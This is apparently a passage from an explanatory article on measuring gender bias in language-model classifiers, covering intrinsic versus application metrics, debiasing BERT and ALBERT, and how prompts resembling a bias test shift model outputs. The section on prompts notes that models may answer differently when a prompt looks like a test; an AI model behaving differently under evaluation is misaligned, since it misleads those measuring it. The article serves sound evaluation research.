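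*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) tested whether such distances predict unequal errors in finished systems. The researchers built systems on embeddings with different amounts of bias, from reduced to deliberately exaggerated, and measured both the distances and the errors. The two usually did not correlate.

One possible reason is that they measured different biases. The distances might cover words for science and art while the finished system makes mistakes about nurses and carpenters. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) therefore repeated the comparison with matching words, for example by measuring the distances for the occupations in WinoBias. The distances were then reliable in some settings but not in others. Mismatched words explain part of the earlier result, but a developer would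 still need to check the finished system.

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) studied BERT and ALBERT, whose representation of a word depends on the sentence around it. They applied three methods for reducing gender bias inside the models before fine-tuning them on biographies and toxic comments. One method appeared to reduce bias sharply on one internal measure but increase it on the other, and another method showed the reverse.

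They then trained a simple classifier to detect gender in the supposedly corrected representations. It could still predict which gender people stereotypically associate with words such as "nurse" and "engineer", although in some cases the link between the representations and gender had become weaker.

None of the three methods, used alone, significantly narrowed the true-positive-rate gap between women and men. But one of them, Sent-debias, which removes a gender direction from sentence representations, significantly reduced how much the output changed after a gender swap. A developer who ran only the swap test would have concluded that Sent-debias worked. Changing the fine-tuning texts, by deleting gendered words or adding swapped copies, improved both measures.

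Tokpo and colleagues also found that the swap measure and the true-positive-rate gap tended to rise and fall together across their experiments. A correlation across many training methods can have exceptions, such as the Sent-debias result. Several of the methods changed the fine-tuning texts, which improved both measures and would by itself produce a correlation. A developer therefore has reason to expect that fixing one problem may help with the other, but cannot calculate one gap from the other.

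### Prompts that look like a bias test

A measurement can also fail to predict ordinary behaviour because the prompt changes the result. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models to associate pronouns with physical traits such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. One version put the trait after the words "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear". Another put it after "What gendered pronoun immediately comes to mind when you hear".

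They measured the change as half the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Suppose a model's probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10% with the plain prompt, and 20%, 30% and 50% with the one that mentions gender:

Change = ½ × (|0.60 − 0.20| + |0.30 − 0.30| + |0.10 − 0.50|) = 0.40

In this example, 40% of the probability has moved from "he" to "they". In most of the models tested, the average change was about 0.5. Prompts that looked more like a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests, the scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed direction.

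They do not claim that the models knew they were being tested. A model could have learned from its training data that text about gender bias tends to contain more neutral language. Some of the change may also be a sensible response to a different question, since asking for a pronoun is not the same as asking for any word. Either way, the pronouns a model uses in a bias test may differ from those it uses elsewhere.

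When a classifier consists of a language model and a prompt, a test that changes the prompt measures a different system. For example, if a tester adds "Assess this candidate without gender bias" and the employer's own prompt has no such sentence, the test may miss bias in the system the employer uses. The safest approach is to use the employer's exact prompt and send the two versions of each text separately, so that the model never receives them together. The problem is less serious for a fine-tuned classifier that receives only a biography, because it has no instruction to react to.

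### From one classifier to the language model behind it

A swap result applies only to the combination of language model, fine-tuning or prompt, scoring rule and kind of text that was tested. The same model can favor women in one task and men in another. In the Japanese CV audit by Hoffstedde and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave higher scores to CVs under women's names, but in the salary experiment it advised women to ask for almost $16,000 less than men. GPT-5.4 judged male narrators more harshly in GAMA-Bench, while its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, recommended higher salaries to men.

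These results are compatible if a model has learned separate associations about competence, pay and blame. In that case, the model has no single level of gender bias for a classifier test to estimate, and averaging the results would hide most of what matters. A pass on CV scores is still useful evidence about another CV screen that uses the same model, a similar prompt and similar applications, but it is very weak evidence about the feedback the model writes to rejected applicants.

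A classifier's failure on the test does not reliably show that the underlying language model is biased, because the developer may have introduced the bias during fine-tuning. In the 2018 competition, for example, the training tweets introduced some of the bias. To find out whether the language model contributed, a developer could fine-tune it again with gender-swapped copies added to the training texts, then repeat the test. If the gap disappears, the original training texts were probably the main cause, although the copies can also suppress a bias that the language model already had. Running the same swap on the language model with a plain prompt, before any fine-tuning, would help distinguish these two explanations.
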